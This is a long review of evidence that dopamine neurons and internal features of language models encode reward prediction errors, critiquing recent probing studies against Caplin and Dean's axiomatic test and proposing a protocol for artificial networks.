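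Dopamine neurons vary in what they respond to. The Transmitter describes a 2019 study of mice in a virtual maze, in which some neurons responded to visual cues and others to movement or to the mental demands of the task. Nathaniel Daw, one of the researchers, had expected a simple RPE model to explain the data, but it did not. He and his colleagues now propose that each neuron calculates an error from information about only some features of the world, and that the population can together supply the full prediction error.

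Dopamine in the striatum also fluctuates when a mouse moves spontaneously, and even when it sits still. In a 2023 study, these background changes overshadowed the response to reward. An experimenter can remove them by averaging over many trials, as the axiomatic tests do. But a cell that receives the dopamine has to respond on each trial, so it may be unable to use a quantity that is clear in the average.

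Joshua Dudman and Luke Coddington propose that dopamine sets how fast an animal learns, rather than being the error itself. Mah, Golden and Constantinople (2024), in *Dopamine transients encode reward prediction errors independent of learning rates*, tested whether dopamine varies with learning rate in rats. Tones signalled how much water was on offer, and the offers came in rich, poor and mixed blocks. An offer of 20 microlitres, which appeared in every kind of block, raised dopamine in poor blocks and lowered it in rich ones, as a reward prediction error should. The rats' behaviour showed that they learned faster just after a change of block, but their dopamine responses to a given error were no larger then. This counts against the idea that dopamine carries the error multiplied by the learning rate. It is weaker evidence against Dudman and Coddington, whose proposal is about the slow decline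 in learning as an animal masters a task.

### Neurons that hold different predictions

In the standard theory, every dopamine neuron has the same prediction, the average reward. Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, suggested that the predictions differ between neurons, so that together they describe the whole range of possible rewards.

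The differences arise from a small change to the learning rule. Each neuron multiplies positive errors by one number, α⁺, and negative errors by another, α⁻, and its prediction moves up or down in proportion to the result. The prediction settles where the upward and downward moves cancel out on average. Take a lottery with even chances of 4 and −4, and a neuron with an α⁺ of 3 and an α⁻ of 1. Its prediction b must satisfy

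3 × (4 − b) = 1 × (b + 4)

so b is 2, although the average reward is 0. With the two multipliers swapped, b is −2. A reward of 1 would then disappoint the first neuron and please the second.

Dabney and colleagues found this pattern in recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of water at random, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. When the amount was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 dopamine neurons fired significantly above their resting rate and 10 fired significantly below it. Each neuron switched from pausing to firing at a similar amount in both halves of the data, so noise does not explain the differences between neurons. Neurons that responded more steeply to positive errors tended to switch at larger amounts, as the learning rule predicts. In a second task, odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Compared with the average neuron, ten of 31 neurons had a response to the 50%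 odour that was significantly closer to their response to the 90% odour, and nine had one that was significantly closer to their response to the 10% odour.

Later work has found similar codes outside the dopamine neurons. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports that individual neurons at the front of the primate brain encode different predictions. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* describes two classes of striatal neurons in mice, one mainly encoding the best possible rewards and the other the worst. Destroying the dopamine inputs disrupted this code but left the encoding of the average reward intact.

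If a neuron follows Dabney's rule exactly, it passes Caplin and Dean's test. We can define the reward of each prize as its amount and the reward of each lottery as the neuron's own prediction. The combining function is the amount minus the prediction, multiplied by α⁺ if the difference is positive and α⁻ if it is negative. This function rises with the reward received, falls with the reward predicted, and is 0 for every fully expected prize.

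But two such neurons can rank the same lotteries differently. Suppose lottery p pays 0 with probability 2/3, and 4 or −4 with probability 1/6 each, while lottery q pays 4 or −4 with probability 1/2 each. The first neuron's prediction is 1 for p and 2 for q, so it ranks q higher, as a risk-seeking person would. The second neuron's prediction is −1 for p and −2 for q, so it ranks p higher. Both signals are exact prediction errors, each with its own r. If the animal always chooses p over q, only the second neuron can fit the choice-consistent representation.

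Real neurons may not follow the rule so closely. The task with seven amounts of water had only one lottery, so it could not test A1 or A2. Dabney and colleagues also left out the first 200 milliseconds after the reward, when the neurons responded positively to every amount. As in Hart's experiment, the evidence for a prediction error depends on which time window is analysed.

### Why adding signals can mislead

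Most measurements of dopamine combine the output of many cells. This can make a pass or a failure misleading.

The two-part accumbens response in the 2010 scans raised the possibility that signals that fail the test add up to one that passes. In a simpler case, one group of cells responds only to the reward received, and another responds to minus the expected reward. With a win of 5 and a loss of 5, they give these values:

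| | Win at 0.25 | Loss at 0.25 | Certain win | Certain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward received | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Minus expected reward | 2.5 | 2.5 | −5 | 5 |
| Sum | 7.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Each group violates A3, but their sum is the ordinary prediction error and meets all three conditions. Stenner and colleagues' recordings suggested that a slow measurement of the accumbens could produce the same sum. When a probe adds up activations in an artificial network, the subtraction can also happen in the probe rather than in the network.

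The reverse can happen too. The optimistic and pessimistic neurons above both pass, but they give these signals for the two prizes that both lotteries contain:

| | 4 from p | 4 from q | Difference | −4 from p | −4 from q | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic neuron | 9 | 6 | 3 | −5 | −6 | 1 |
| Pessimistic neuron | 5 | 6 | −1 | −9 | −6 | −3 |
| Sum | 14 | 12 | 2 | −14 | −12 | −2 |

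Both prizes give a larger signal from p than from q in the optimistic neuron and a smaller one in the pessimistic neuron, and A2 allows either pattern. In the sum, the better prize gives a larger signal from p than from q while the worse prize gives a smaller one, which A2 forbids. An experimenter who recorded only the sum would conclude that no RPE model could explain it, even though it consists entirely of prediction errors.

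As with pooled subjects, the sum does pass if the signals rank both the prizes and the lotteries the same way. With only two prizes, all of Dabney's neurons rank both the same way, because each neuron's prediction rises with the chance of the better prize. The experiments with two prizes therefore avoided this kind of false failure, but they could not have revealed differences in how risk affects the neurons' predictions.

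### A circuit that takes the difference

A sum can look like a subtraction, so it matters whether individual dopamine neurons receive the result of an actual subtraction. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) traced part of the calculation in mice to the connection between D1 neurons in the striatum and dopamine neurons in the midbrain.

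They first replaced natural rewards with a burst of light that released dopamine in the accumbens, and on some trials an odour came before the light. Over several days, D1 neurons began to respond to the odour, and dopamine developed the pattern that Schultz and colleagues had seen in monkeys, with a rise at the odour and a dip when the light did not come. These effects were small, at about 5% of the response to unannounced water.

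They then stimulated the D1 neurons directly in mice that had learned nothing. If D1 activity represents value, a TD circuit should respond to changes in it. Over very short time steps, and with no reward, the TD error per unit of time becomes

dV/dt + V × ln γ

where dV/dt is how fast the value is rising. Dopamine should therefore jump when stimulation starts and dip when it stops. In between, V is steady, so only the second term remains. It is negative because γ is less than 1. The reason is that the value ought to grow as a reward gets nearer, so a value that stays the same is a mild disappointment.

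Dopamine did all of these things. It also settled further below its resting level when the stimulation was stronger, which a circuit that measured only the rate of change would not do. Single dopamine neurons showed the same pattern, so pooling different cells did not produce it. Campbell and colleagues used these neurons' responses to estimate a γ of 0.53 per second, at which a reward two seconds away is worth 28% of an immediate one.

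In a further experiment with real water, the team silenced the region of the accumbens that holds these D1 neurons. Dopamine neurons then responded much more to water cued by an odour, but not to uncued water, and their response to the odour shrank. This is what should happen if the region supplies the prediction that the dopamine neurons subtract.

The debate was still open in June 2026, when Mesa (2026) reported on it in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*. Daw thought the findings strengthened the RPE model but said it remained unclear how the brain decides what a reward is worth and how different areas use the error. Namboodiri called the study valuable but said it did not "totally rule out" ANCCR, which also involves a difference in value between successive states. Kauê Costa, who was not involved in the study, wanted to see whether stimulating the circuit changes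 an animal's choices. Naoshige Uchida, who led the work, does not claim that all reward learning depends on TD errors, or even on dopamine.

### What silencing dopamine adds

When a cue comes without warning, the TD error is γ times the cue's value, so recordings at that moment cannot distinguish an error signal from a value signal. An experiment published in 2020 distinguished them by using light to silence dopamine neurons in 16 rats.

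The rats first learned that a visual cue, A, led to food. In one part of the experiment, a new sound came before A and no food followed. Rats normally learn to expect food after such a sound, because A is already valuable. They learned less when the light silenced dopamine at the start of A than when it did so between trials. Both theories predict this, because silencing dopamine would remove either the error that teaches the rat about the sound or the value of A that produces the error.

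The other part used an effect called blocking. If A already predicts the food, a rat that gets A and a new sound together, followed by the same food, learns little about the sound because it already expects the food. If the dopamine response to A carries A's value, silencing it should remove the prediction, so the food would be surprising and the rat would learn about the sound. If the response is only an error, silencing it should leave the prediction intact, and the rat should still learn little about the sound.

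The sound stayed blocked. Rats responded to it no more than to a similar sound for which the light had come between trials, and they responded less to both than to a control sound that had not been blocked. The prediction was again of no difference, but the same intervention had disrupted learning in the same rats in the other part of the study, so it was strong enough to affect learning. The result favours an error signal over a value signal, but it does not show whether the error is about value or about other features of what comes next.

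In 2026, Jeong and colleagues used silencing to support ANCCR. Mice learned that each of two tones, A and B, led to sugar half the time. One group then heard only A, without sugar, until they stopped licking after it. Another group heard A without sugar, mixed with B trials that still led to sugar. After a further phase in which neither tone led to sugar, the experimenters restored the original odds. The first group started licking after A again within a few trials. The second group relearned it as slowly as they had learned it the first time, and 40% of them never relearned it.

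ANCCR explains this by proposing that each sugar reward on a B trial weakens the backward link from sugar to A, because the reward comes without A. When light silenced dopamine for five seconds after the sugar on B trials, the mice kept their memory of A and relearned it quickly. So dopamine on B trials affected the mice's memory of tone A, even though A was not playing.

One result counts against another possible explanation, that the mice treated the whole phase as a separate situation in which neither tone led to sugar. The light pushed dopamine below its resting level, so the mice may have learned from the B trials as if the sugar had not come. Theories of this kind hold that an animal keeps different predictions for different situations, including ones it has to infer. They predict that the memory of A should be preserved if the B trials begin only after several days of A alone. A later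 group of mice was trained this way and still lost the memory.

These results are hard to reconcile with simple TD learning, but they do not show that dopamine fails Caplin and Dean's test. Even if a signal equals the reward received minus the reward expected whenever a lottery pays out, the brain could use it to decide when to search earlier events for causes.

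## What is the evidence for reward and prediction-error features in language models?

Researchers have recently reported value and prediction-error signals inside language models, which are networks that write text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The most explicit report, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026), describes "value neurons", which predict whether a model will solve a problem, and "dopamine neurons", which encode the TD error of each step in its reasoning. Xu and colleagues use these names as analogies and do not claim a biological match. They did not test Caplin and Dean's conditions, but their methods show which conditions the data could help test.

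### Value neurons

Each layer of a language model gives every token a hidden state, a list of numbers that Xu and colleagues call neurons. They gave several models problems in subjects such as mathematics, science and coding, and scored each final answer 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The value of an unfinished answer is then the chance that the model will get the problem right.

The value probe reads the hidden state at one layer. Xu and colleagues trained it by TD learning to make its output at each token close to its output at the next, and its last output close to the final score. They then ranked the neurons by the total size of the weights connecting each one to the probe, and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The probe predicted success about as well as before with 99% of the neurons removed, and the remaining 1% are the value neurons.

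In Xu and colleagues' tests, the value neurons predicted success only moderately well before the models began writing their answers. Their AUC averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of problems. The AUC is the chance that a problem the model solved gets a higher score than one it failed, so guessing gives 0.5. The length of the question alone averaged 0.62, and in the smallest model it predicted success better than the value neurons did on both sets. By the end of the answer, when the model's full working was available, the value neurons' AUC was mostly above 0.8. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also reports that probes can predict success in advance, but less well when the model reasons at length. In one such case, a linear probe had an AUC of 0.64 and a non-linear one 0.76.

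Pruning shows that a few neurons are enough for the probe, but not that the information is concentrated in them, because other neurons in the hidden state can carry the same information. It would be concentrated in those few only if a probe using the other 99% of neurons predicted success poorly.

### What happened when the value neurons were removed

Xu and colleagues next zeroed the value neurons in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested the model on the MATH500 problems. The intact model solved 75.2% of them.

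| Layer | Value neurons removed | Random neurons removed | Neurons chosen by Wanda removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

Each column shows the result of removing 1% of the layer's neurons. Wanda is a standard method for finding a network's most important parts, so it is a stricter control than choosing neurons at random.

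Removing the value neurons in layer 2 cut accuracy by 38 points on MATH500, 40 on another set of maths problems and 16 on science questions. Factual recall changed little, with accuracy rising by 3.6 points on one set of questions and falling by 3.0 on another. Xu and colleagues suggest that the neurons may be specific to reward.

Another explanation is that damage is more likely to ruin a long answer than a short one. Suppose the damage gives every word a 0.2% chance of making the answer wrong. A 500-word solution would then be right 37% of the time, and a five-word answer 99% of the time. The neurons would seem specific to reasoning even if they had nothing to do with reward. The model also got nearly every problem wrong when layer 5 lost its value neurons, which is odd. We might expect a model without its value signal to misjudge its own progress, but not to lose the ability to do mathematics.

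Xu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary and name two possible confounds. A probe trained on a different set of answers might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with those that have unusually large activations. They partly addressed the second by removing four other kinds of unusually influential unit, which lowered performance by at most 11 points. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication, but do not give its results.

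The value neurons seem to be a stable property of the model. Xu and colleagues compared a model before and after reinforcement learning (training by reward). The overlap they report implies that about 44% of the value neurons were the same in both, compared with 1% expected by chance, so many of them probably formed during ordinary training on text. But neurons with unusually large activations might also persist through reinforcement learning, so the overlap does not rule out the second confound.

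### Dopamine neurons

For the dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues needed a TD error for each step of an answer. They divided the answers into paragraphs and had the model complete each answer several times from the end of every paragraph. The fraction of correct completions gave the value at that point. Because no reward arrives until the end, the TD error for a paragraph is

δ(t) = γV(t) − V(t−1)

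where V(t−1) and V(t) are the values before and after it. Xu and colleagues set γ at almost exactly 1, so this is simply the change in the chance of success. If 3 of 10 completions succeed before a paragraph and 8 of 10 after it, the error is about +0.5.

They trained a second probe to predict these errors from the average hidden state over the paragraph, and pruned it in the same way. As evidence, they report that the rank correlation between the predicted and estimated errors stayed roughly constant as they pruned. This correlation is 1 if the predicted and estimated errors fall in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

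Xu and colleagues used only paragraphs with an estimated error above 0.3 in absolute value for both training and testing. Of the four cutoffs they tried, 0.3 gave the highest correlation. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation averaged 0.281 across layers with this cutoff, compared with 0.152 with a cutoff of 0.1.

A cutoff is useful because the estimates are noisy. Suppose the true chance of success is 0.5 both before and after a paragraph, and the experimenter estimates each from eight completions. The two estimates will differ by more than 0.1 about 80% of the time, and by more than 0.3 about 21% of the time. A low cutoff therefore includes many errors that are only noise, which may be why the correlation was lower at 0.1.

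### Applying the three conditions

To apply Caplin and Dean's conditions, we can treat the position before a paragraph as the lottery and the position after it as the prize. A1 then requires that, from any given starting position, a better new position give a larger signal than a worse one. A2 requires the signal for any given new position to be larger when the starting position was less promising. A3 requires every paragraph that leaves the model's chance of success unchanged to give the same signal, whether the model is almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail.

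The cutoff removes the cases needed to test A3. The table compares a TD error with a signal that depends only on the value of the new position.

| Chance of success before and after | TD error | Value-only signal | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, then 0.9 | +0.8 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.5, then 0.9 | +0.4 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.9, then 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | No |
| 0.1, then 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.5, then 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | Yes |
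| 0.9, then 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.1 | Yes |

In the remaining rows, the value-only signal is high whenever the error is positive and low whenever it is negative. This is because, on a scale from 0 to 1, a rise of 0.5 must end at 0.5 or above and a fall of 0.5 must end at 0.5 or below. If rises and falls of a fixed size are equally common and equally likely to start anywhere the scale allows, the correlation between the new value and the TD error is 0.19 for changes of 0.1, 0.60 for changes of 0.3 and 0.87 for changes of 0.5. Keeping only the large errors therefore makes value correlate more strongly with prediction error, and even a noisy value signal could reach 0.281.

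The remaining data could still distinguish a TD error from a value-only signal, because a TD error would be twice as large in the first row as in the second, while a value-only signal would be the same in both. Xu and colleagues include no such control in their main experiments or appendices, so it remains unclear whether the signal falls as the earlier value rises.

The experimenters also supply the expectation in these calculations, by measuring how often the model's completions succeed. This success rate need not match any estimate inside the model. Suppose the model's internal estimate is 0.8 for a problem that it solves 20% of the time. When a bad paragraph ruins the answer, the experimenters record an error of −0.2, but the model's own error would be −0.8. The 2010 brain-scan experiment avoided most of this problem by telling people the odds.

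Another problem is that the correlation is measured on the probe's output, and the probe may do the subtraction itself. Xu and colleagues also give examples of single neurons, such as one in layer 5 that peaks when the model finds a key step in a problem and dips when it makes a mistake. They show this in two answers to MATH500 problems and two from another set, which is suggestive but doesn't establish how the neuron behaves in general. The neuron's pattern changed when they removed 20% of the value-ranked neurons, but they had already shown that removing 1% can cripple the model. They did not report removing the dopamine neurons.

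### Guided search

Xu and colleagues also had models write four candidate paragraphs at each step, and kept the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. With this method, three models solved an average of 72.3% of MATH500 problems, compared with 66.1% when the researchers kept a random candidate and 67.3% when the models judged their own candidates. On a different set of maths problems, a probe trained on MATH500 gave 94.4% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for random choice.

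This result is useful, but it can't show that the probe measures a prediction error. All four candidates start from the same point, so the same earlier value is subtracted from each, and ranking them by TD error gives the same order as ranking them by value.

*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) trains a value estimator on a model's hidden states and uses its predictions as the baseline in reinforcement learning. The training program subtracts this baseline from the reward, so the program computes a prediction error even if the network encodes only a value.

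Surprise is another possible explanation for the dopamine probe. Xu and colleagues motivate their work with a formula for an ideal model that balances reward against variety in its choices:

log π(a | s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

The left side is the log-probability of writing token a in state s, Q is the value of doing so, and τ sets the weight given to variety. Adding a token leads to exactly one new state, so Q is the value of that state, and the right side is a TD error divided by τ. In such a model, a feature that tracked how improbable the text was would look like a prediction error. Real models are not ideal in this sense, and choosing candidates by their average log-probability solved only 64.2% of the problems. The dopamine probe therefore seems to detect something more useful than surprise.

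### A baseline that uses no hidden states

Position in the answer is a simpler alternative explanation. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which a failing answer becomes unrecoverable, meaning the chance of success falls to 10% or less and stays there. They compared probes with a rule that uses no hidden states and always picks the step at a fixed fraction of the answer's length.

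No single probe beat the rule. In a 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat it in any of ten runs, although an average of five such probes did under one of two training settings. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a value probe trained on completions also did worse than the rule. The probe's estimates of the value at each step had a larger average error than always guessing zero.

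Probes trained in different ways also gave opposite results on the same hidden states. In the larger model, one probe scored unrecoverable answers higher than recoverable ones 76% of the time, while another did so 40% of the time.

These results do not refute Xu and colleagues, who studied other models and a different target. Subhnil and colleagues also had noisy labels, based on 4 to 16 completions per step, and for about half of the answers they read the final step's hidden state from an earlier step. But to support a claim about errors at particular steps, a method must predict them better than a guess based on position would, and Xu and colleagues do not report that comparison for their correlation.

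### Temporal-difference features in Llama

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3 70B, which Meta trained mainly to predict text, learns from rewards described in its prompt. The prompt lists earlier choices and their results, and the model can improve from them without any change to its weights.

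In the first task, the model chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then chose again to win points. Each route always gave the same number of points. The model played 100 games of 30 rounds and often found the best route, while a smaller Llama model did no better than chance. Q-learning, a form of TD learning that estimates the value of each action, described the choices better than a version that used only immediate points.

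Demircan and colleagues trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of the language model's 80 layers and searched for features that followed the Q-learning model's TD errors. The best feature, in layer 34, had a correlation of 0.58 with those errors. The comparison again depends on auxiliary assumptions. According to the appendix, they averaged the TD error over the last four moves, and they chose four partly because it fitted the language model's internal activity well.

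They then set the TD feature to zero, which lowered the model's score and made its choices less like those of Q-learning. Zeroing the feature with the lowest correlation did not reduce the similarity to Q-learning. When they multiplied the TD feature by −10, features in later layers followed values and TD errors less closely. This is better causal evidence than Xu and colleagues have for their dopamine neurons, though a feature unrelated to the task is a weak control.

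In the second task, Demircan and colleagues gave Llama the moves of Q-learning agents that were learning to cross a five-by-five grid, and had it predict their next moves. Each move earned −1 point, except the one that reached the goal, which earned +1. Llama predicted the moves better when the prompt contained the true rewards than when it contained random ones. The researchers found features that correlated at 0.75 or higher with the agents' TD errors. Setting four of these features to zero made the predictions clearly worse, while doing the same to control features had little effect.

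The high correlations may partly reflect change over time. An agent's errors are large at first and shrink as it learns, so a feature that changed steadily through the prompt would correlate with them even if it did not encode them. Demircan and colleagues also compared the features with the errors of agents that considered only immediate reward and of agents that received random rewards, but these comparisons would not necessarily reveal such a feature.

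The third task had no rewards. The model read a list of words generated by a random walk around a network of 15 points, and predicted the next word. TD learning can apply here if the quantity to predict is how often the walk will visit each point. Features in the model correlated with these TD errors at up to 0.60, but with a measure of surprise at only 0.18. The best possible accuracy was 25%, and setting the best TD feature to zero cut the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

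This is the most direct test of prediction error against surprise in these studies. However, the TD error for each point includes a term that is 1 when the walk is at that point and 0 otherwise. Until learning cancels this term, a feature that only recognizes a particular word could correlate with the error. Because the errors concern future locations, a positive result is evidence for TD learning in general, not for a *reward* prediction error.

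Unlike Xu and colleagues' data, the first task is better suited to testing A3 than A1 and A2. Once the model has learned the game, 6 points from one route and 9 from another are equally expected, so A3 requires the feature to respond equally to both. Testing A1 and A2 requires two different prizes from the same lottery. The task has few such cases because each route gives only one amount, except in versions where the rules changed midway. Demircan and colleagues report a correlation over the whole run, which does not separate these cases.

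The feature could also fail because the units of their sparse autoencoders cannot go below zero. If the feature is already at zero after a small disappointment, a larger one cannot lower it. The feature would then respond to the odds after good outcomes but not after bad ones, which violates A2.

### Does learning from reward require a prediction error?

A language model can certainly compute TD errors in principle. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a result by Wang and colleagues, who chose the weights of a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so that each layer carries out one round of TD learning on the examples in the prompt:

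new w = w + Σ (R + γ w·φ′ − w·φ) φ

φ and φ′ are lists of numbers describing a state and the state after it, R is the reward, and w·φ is the estimated value. The expression in brackets is the TD error, so this network computes it by construction.

Trained models may not use this method, however. Fang (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer on navigation and planning tasks modelled on rodent experiments. It learned new environments quickly. It stored intermediate results in its memory of earlier steps and used them when it had to choose. This strategy matched neither standard model-free learning, which includes simple TD learning, nor standard planning with a model of the environment. Successful learning from reward is therefore weak evidence for a prediction error inside the network.

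Some reported features concern only the reward received. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) examined the attention heads of Qwen3-32B, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. The prompt contained earlier pieces of creative writing with rewards of 1 or 10. Many heads attended more to the high-reward pieces, and others attended more to the low-reward pieces. This comparison did not vary the expected reward, so it cannot distinguish reward from prediction error. It also cannot easily distinguish reward from the quality of the writing.

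### A direction for being on the right track

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) make the strongest recent claim about value. They looked in Qwen3-8B for a direction that tracks how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. They started with 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 each time. They computed the value axis from the first paragraph after the player discovers the rule, by taking the average hidden state after the point where the text satisfies the rule and subtracting the average before it.

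On new rules, the axis separated the earlier and later parts of such paragraphs with an AUC above 0.95. However, the high-value words always come later in the paragraph, so a direction that tracked position could do the same. The evidence from other tasks is more persuasive. On competition maths problems, activity along the axis was higher when the model affirmed that its answer was correct. The pattern reversed when the model was asked whether its answer was *incorrect*, so the axis does not simply track the word "yes". Activity also dropped just before the model abandoned an approach.

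Interventions on the hidden state had matching effects. Pushing it toward high value made the model backtrack less and write code with fewer comments, and pushing it toward low value did the reverse. Jiang and colleagues also cite independent evidence, from training models with reinforcement learning, of a related axis that affects backtracking and stated confidence.

But a result on code counts against interpreting the axis as the chance of success. The axis gave higher scores to working programs than to programs with bugs, as it should. It also gave higher scores to programs with ordinary variable names than to the same programs with single-letter names, even though renaming variables does not stop a program from working. It separated these two groups more clearly than it separated correct code from code with logical bugs. The axis may partly measure how clear or typical the code looks,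 although the model may also be less confident about code that is hard to read.

Jiang and colleagues found a further limit when they trained models to prefer a particular word. After training, the preferred word had the highest score among the options 36% of the time, up from 21%, but this increase appeared only when the model itself used the word. Raising a word's score in the user's message did not make the model choose it more often. They conclude that the axis reflects confidence in what the model is doing, not how desirable the word is.

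### What the claims become

These studies did not include the comparisons that Caplin and Dean's test requires, so none of the signals has passed or failed it. The table gives the wording that the published evidence supports.

| Claim | Evidence on A1 to A3 | Supported wording |
|---|---|---|
| Value neurons (Xu and colleagues) | Not a prediction-error claim | A probe using 1% of a layer's neurons predicts success moderately well, and removing those neurons badly damages reasoning |
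| Dopamine neurons (Xu and colleagues) | A1 and A2 not tested; cases for A3 removed | A probe's output correlates with large changes in the chance of success, and helps to choose between next steps |
| TD features (Demircan and colleagues) | Few cases for A1 and A2; cases for A3 not compared | Some features correlate with the TD errors of an assumed learning model, and removing them impairs performance on the tasks |
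| Reward-tracking attention heads (*Reward Is Enough*) | Expectation not varied | Some heads give more or less attention to text with a higher reward |
| Value axis (Jiang and colleagues) | Not a prediction-error claim | A direction follows and influences the model's confidence in its current approach |

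## How would the test be run on an artificial network?

No published study appears to have applied Caplin and Dean's conditions to an artificial network. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, draws on their work and extends the argument to artificial agents, whose internal reward signals Zhu calls "computational quantities and not welfare measures", but the argument is purely conceptual. The closest experiment is Xu and colleagues' work on "dopamine neurons". The activity of their example neuron rises when a model that lacked confidence succeeds and falls when a confident model fails, but a feature that responded only to good news would show the same pattern.

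The following protocol is therefore a proposal, which adapts the human gambling tasks to a language model.

1. Choose two prizes, one of which the model demonstrably prefers or was rewarded for in training.
2. State the chance of winning in the prompt, or teach it by example, at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.
3. Reveal the outcome in the text.
4. Read one feature, fixed in advance, at that point.
5. Repeat this over many rewordings and average the readings, which gives δ(z, p) for the eight possible combinations of prize and lottery.
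6. Check the three conditions.

The last step takes seven comparisons. Three test A1, by comparing a win with a loss at each of the three uncertain lotteries. Three test A2, by checking that each pair of those lotteries ranks in the same order for wins as for losses. One tests A3, by comparing the certain prizes.

### What counts as a prize for a model?

People want $5, but it is unclear what a language model wants, if anything, so one approach is to measure its preferences. *AI Wellbeing* does this in several independent ways, whose results agree more closely in larger models, and identifies a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. When given the chance, the models try to end the bad ones. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) combines models' reports of their preferences with tests of their behaviour. Its announcement, *New experimental paper on LLM welfare*,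 reports that the measures supported one another to a notable degree.

Such preferences may not carry over from one setting to another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results of tests of whether models choose consistently depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. An experimenter should therefore measure the preference with the same model version and style of prompt used for the lotteries.

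The other approach is to create the prize by training. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, trained several language models in mazes made of emoji. They rewarded moves onto a ruler, punished moves onto a rolodex, and treated moves onto a receipt as neutral. They chose these symbols because none has much emotional association, so a model is unlikely to have learned from ordinary text to treat a ruler as good.

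Han and colleagues used the models' activations to compute one direction for rewarded moves and another for punished moves, and the two were nearly opposite. The resulting axis also separated right from wrong answers to maths and general-knowledge questions, at every level of the model's confidence. This resembles A1 if we treat confidence as the odds. But A1 can't distinguish a prediction error from a response to good news, and Han and colleagues offer a third interpretation, that the axis estimates how well the model is doing relative to its goals. The axis is therefore a good candidate for the full test.

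The ruler may be a prize only inside the maze. In a discussion under the work's online summary, *How's it going*, Han doubts that the models "like" the rewarded emoji elsewhere, though the team did not study this rigorously. It would be safer to put the lottery in the maze, for example with a gate that leads to a ruler with probability 0.25 and to a rolodex otherwise.

### Does the model believe the odds?

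A language model's predictions may not match the odds stated in its prompt. Its training text includes many stories in which the unlikely thing happens, and it may process a gamble in a prompt as another story. Experimenters can check for this because the model gives a probability for every possible next word. If the text breaks off at "The wheel stops on", the probability of the winning colour should rise with the stated chance of winning.

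These probabilities also depend on the wording, so a second check is useful. An experimenter can ask the model to choose between two lotteries with the same prizes, so that only the odds matter. Bucher and colleagues did this with people.

Teaching the odds by example can instead bias the agent's estimates. *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (2024) reports that agents learning from examples in their prompt respond more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and the learning rate is 0.3 after a good surprise and 0.1 after a bad one. For win chances of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the estimates then settle around 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. All three are too high, but A1 and A2 only require them to be in the right order, which they are.

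Treating the certain lotteries as uncertain does more harm. Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the model treats a certain outcome as only 95% likely. It then predicts 0.9 before a certain win and −0.9 before a certain loss, so a true prediction error would be 0.1 for the win and −0.1 for the loss. This gap of 0.2 is a tenth of the gap between a win and a loss from any uncertain lottery. It would still violate A3 if the experimenter required exact equality.

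Noise makes A3 too easy to pass in a brain, but exact readings make it too hard to pass in an artificial network, because two different prompts will almost never give identical numbers. With enough rewordings, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The experimenter therefore needs an equivalence test, with a margin fixed in advance and wide enough to allow for the network's uncertainty, as measured by its next-word probabilities.

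### Which number to read

"Feature" has several meanings, and an experimenter who switches between them has more chances to find something that passes the test. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four: a single neuron, a direction, a unit of a sparse autoencoder, and a component of a circuit (a group of parts that together produce some behaviour). The first three each give a single number for every token, as the test requires.

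Whether to test a neuron or a direction depends on where in the network the experimenter looks. In some parts of each layer, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a single neuron can then be a meaningful feature. The residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output, has no such function, so a feature there may lie along any direction.

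The activations of a sparse autoencoder's units cannot be negative, so a network might need one unit for good surprises and another for bad ones. The experimenter could decide in advance to test the difference between the two activations, but the subtraction would then happen outside the network.

The experimenter must also fix the layer and the token. Hart's dopamine result held in only a narrow window of time, and in a language model each word after the outcome is the equivalent of such a window. A reasonable choice of token is the last one in the sentence that reveals the outcome, or one at another position identified using a separate set of prompts.

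### Filling in the eight cells

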